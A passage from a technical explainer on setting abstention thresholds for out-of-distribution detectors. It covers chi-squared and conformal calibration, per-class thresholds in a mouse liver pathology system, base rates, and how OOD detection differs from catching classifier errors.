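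Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use eight measurements of neural collapse to predict which detectors suit a model, with only ID data. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks recommended a shortlist of detectors for each new model, and they scored the shortlist by the regret of its best member. On ResNet-18 networks, this regret was 55% to 80% lower than that of the best fixed detector. On the 47 ImageNet models, it was 1.05, compared with 1.25 for a random shortlist of the same size. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the predictor's shortlist did worse than the random one, with a regret of 3.01 compared with 2.08.

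## Setting a threshold for abstention: an example from tissue pathology

Computing an AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but a system that abstains needs one. Someone has to choose the distance beyond which the system withholds its label.

### The chi-squared threshold

If a class is Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, each term p_i²/λ_i of the squared distance is the square of an independent standard normal variable. The squared distance is the sum of d such terms, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. With 512 features, 95% of the class has a squared distance below about 566. In theory, a threshold of 566 rejects at most 5% of ID inputs, and finding it requires no held-out data.

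Rippel and colleagues computed thresholds from the chi-squared distribution for their factory images and counted how many flawless products the detector wrongly flagged.

| Intended false alarms | Actual, EfficientNet-B0 | Actual, EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 30.4% | 66.1% |
| 4.6% | 19.3% | 56.0% |
| 0.3% | 13.5% | 44.7% |

Even these results required adding altered copies of the images to the training sets. Without the copies, the threshold meant to give a 0.3% false-alarm rate gave 99.8% on the smaller network.

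One cause is the estimated covariance, which inflates the distances of new inputs. With 5,000 training points and 512 features, the average new input has a squared distance of about 570, so a threshold of 566 would reject around half of new inputs. Non-Gaussian features are another cause. Random variation of 10% in the length of the deviations, as in the earlier example, would push about 30% of ID inputs over 566 even with an exact covariance.

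### Thresholds from held-out data

Most practitioners instead read the threshold off the scores of ID inputs that played no part in fitting the detector. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the exact rule. Let N be the number of held-out inputs and α the share of ID inputs one is willing to reject. The threshold is the k-th smallest held-out score, with

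k = (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up.

For 1,000 held-out inputs and α = 5%, k is 950.95 rounded up, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score. A new ID input is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks among the held-out scores, so the detector accepts it with probability at least 95%. This guarantee holds for any feature distribution, but the probability is averaged over possible held-out sets. For a particular set of 1,000, the true acceptance rate typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives stricter limits that hold with high probability for the set actually drawn.

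The same ranking can turn a distance into a p-value, the share of ID inputs whose distance is at least as large. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) computes a p-value from the Mahalanobis distance at each layer and then combines them. The p-values put distances from different layers on a common scale without any OOD examples.

The guarantee also requires future ID inputs to resemble the held-out ones, including in their mix of classes. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold rejects some classes more often than others. If it rejects 1% of one class and 9% of another, the overall rejection rate is 5% when the classes are equally common, but 7.4% when the second class makes up 80% of the inputs.

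### Liver slides with unknown lesions

Drug developers examine animal tissue for signs of toxicity before they test a compound in people, and this takes pathologists a lot of time. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels every pixel of a mouse liver slide as healthy tissue, one of eight known lesions, no tissue or unknown. The main difficulty was the differences between classes.

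Their data were 742 slides from 44 studies, with separate studies reserved for testing. They held out two categories to serve as OOD data. Apoptosis, the death of single cells, is near-OOD because it resembles some of the known lesions. Artifacts such as folds, blur and stains are far-OOD. Artifacts made up about 85% of the OOD test pixels, so the combined OOD results mostly reflect performance on the easier category.

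The features came from DINOv2, with 768 per location. Graf and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained small additional matrices in its attention layers, together with a linear classifier. They estimated the class means and the covariance as in Mahalanobis++. They also averaged features and predictions over 36 overlapping crops. This raised the time per slide from about 3 minutes to 83 minutes, but reduced the share of OOD pixels that the system failed to mark as unknown from 21.1% to 10.6%.

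On the test set, the Mahalanobis score averaged about 1,000 for the known classes, 4,387 for apoptosis and 7,246 for artifacts. A chi-squared threshold meant to accept 99.6% of ID pixels would be about 876, below the average score of the known classes.

### A threshold for each predicted class

A single threshold suited the healthy tissue but not the lesions, whose scores were distributed very differently. Healthy tissue made up about 74% of the annotated training pixels, so it dominated the combined distribution of scores. Microsteatosis, a build-up of tiny fat droplets, made up 0.09%, so a threshold that accepts 99% of all pixels could still reject every pixel of microsteatosis.

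Graf and colleagues therefore grouped the training and validation pixels by predicted class and set a separate threshold for each group, accepting the same share p of pixels in every group. This is also why they measured the distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest one. Suppose the classifier labels a pixel as necrosis, and its squared distance is 1,500 to the necrosis mean and 900 to the inflammation mean. If the necrosis threshold is 1,200, using the nearest-class distance of 900 would let the pixel keep its necrosis label, although it is too far from the necrosis mean. Using the distance to the predicted class, 1,500, the system marks the pixel as unknown.

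Graf and colleagues used labeled anomalies to set the thresholds, but only of the known kinds, which excluded apoptosis and artifact pixels. They tried values of p from 0.95 upward in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the fewest false alarms on healthy validation tissue, provided that the system classified no more than 0.25% of known anomalies as healthy. This gave p = 0.996.

Most of the pixels used to set the thresholds came from the training set, so the procedure isn't a pure held-out calibration. Neighboring pixels are also far from independent, so millions of pixels contain much less information than millions of separate images would.

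| True tissue and outcome | Single threshold | Threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Known anomaly marked as unknown | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| Known anomaly given another known label | 1.43% | 2.26% |
| Known anomaly called healthy | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| OOD anomaly given a known anomaly label | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| OOD anomaly called healthy | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Healthy tissue called anomalous | 0.32% | 0.35% |

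With separate thresholds, the system recognized far more of the known lesions but gave many more unknown ones a known label. Graf and colleagues prefer this trade-off because known lesions are likely to be more common. Their main concern is lesions being called healthy, which rarely happened with either version. The false alarm rate on healthy tissue was 0.35%, of which 0.25 points came from the classifier predicting a known anomaly and the rest from the distance.

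The other scores Graf and colleagues tested missed many more OOD pixels. With a threshold per class, the system classified 30.1% of OOD pixels as healthy when it used softmax confidence and 20.7% when it used the energy score. Part of this gap comes from choosing p on a validation set that contained no OOD pixels. When they chose p on the test set, the energy score's figure fell to 4.0%, still well above the Mahalanobis score's 0.11%. Normalizing the features made little difference here, reducing false alarms from 0.38% to 0.35% at the same p.

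### Base rates

The share of rejected inputs that are OOD depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 21%, the average that Müller and Hein measured for Mahalanobis++ on two of their better ImageNet models.

| | Inputs | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 79 | 21 |
| ID | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

The detector rejects 574 inputs, and only 79 of them, about 14%, are OOD. In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs,

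share of rejections that are OOD = π(1 − FPR) / (π(1 − FPR) + (1 − π)(1 − TPR)).

If 10% of inputs were OOD, the same detector's rejections would be 64% OOD. At 0.1%, they would be under 2% OOD.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports the same effect for detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were generated, 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble that raised false alarms 9.4 times as often. The paper recommends that practitioners set thresholds based on their own base rate.

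A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is conventional for comparing detectors, but it can be a poor choice in practice. In the example, raising the acceptance rate to 99% would cut the wrongly rejected ID inputs from 495 to 99. If the detector still rejected 60 of the 100 OOD inputs, 38% of its rejections would be OOD. Whether this is better depends on how bad a missed OOD input is compared with an unnecessary review.

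One can also look at the accepted inputs. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) sets a minimum for the share of accepted inputs that are ID and another for the share of ID inputs accepted, then minimizes classification errors within those limits. In the example, 99.8% of accepted inputs are ID, but accepting every input would already give 99%.

The liver system raises far fewer false alarms. If 1% of the tissue were abnormal, and the detection and false-alarm rates were the same as in the test, about 74% of the pixels it flagged would be abnormal. If 0.1% of the tissue were abnormal, about 22% of the flagged pixels would be.

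### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

On slides from a toxicology study, the liver system marked some healthy cells as unknown because they contained little glycogen, unlike most of the healthy training tissue. Graf and colleagues don't regard this as a mistake, since the cells did differ from the training data, but a pathologist would have been right to call them healthy. A large distance shows that the features are unusual, but the predicted label may still be right, and an input with familiar features can still be misclassified.

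Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much detecting OOD inputs differs from detecting the classifier's errors. Using 27 OOD datasets and two networks, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD input and accepts every ID input, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. When the OOD images showed new classes, every prediction on them was wrong by definition, so every rejection was justified. Even so, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on ID images. It missed more when the OOD images were altered or adversarial versions of ID images.

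An OOD detector misses a larger share of a classifier's errors when OOD inputs are rare. One of their classifiers was 93.7% accurate on CIFAR-10. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were images of new classes, it would misclassify all 100 of them and about 620 of the ID images. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 errors on new classes, or 14% of the total.

A perfect OOD detector can reject many images that the classifier labels correctly. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the CIFAR-10 images, the classifier still labeled 80.4% of them correctly. If those images count as OOD, a perfect detector rejects them all, and about four in five of those rejections discard a correct label.

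The choice between counting errors and counting OOD inputs can also change which detector looks best. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), softmax confidence had an FPR 27.5 points higher than GradNorm, a gradient-based score, when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points lower when only correctly classified images did. The usual evaluation penalizes a detector for rejecting ID images that the classifier mislabels, though a user would probably want it to reject them.

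OOD scores carry some information about errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) found that every detector it tested separated OOD images from correctly classified CIFAR-10 images much better than from misclassified ones, which suggests that misclassified images also tend to look unfamiliar. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at detecting misclassified ID images, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. A system that must catch both problems could therefore use a Mahalanobis threshold for unfamiliar inputs and a confidence threshold for doubtful labels. The two would have to be calibrated together, because each rejects some ID inputs that the other accepts. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes evaluating both kinds of detection jointly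 as more realistic but still under-explored.

Some inputs pass both thresholds. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on dogs. The training task doesn't require the network to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Softmax confidence can't separate inputs whose features coincide either, because the network computes its logits from those features.
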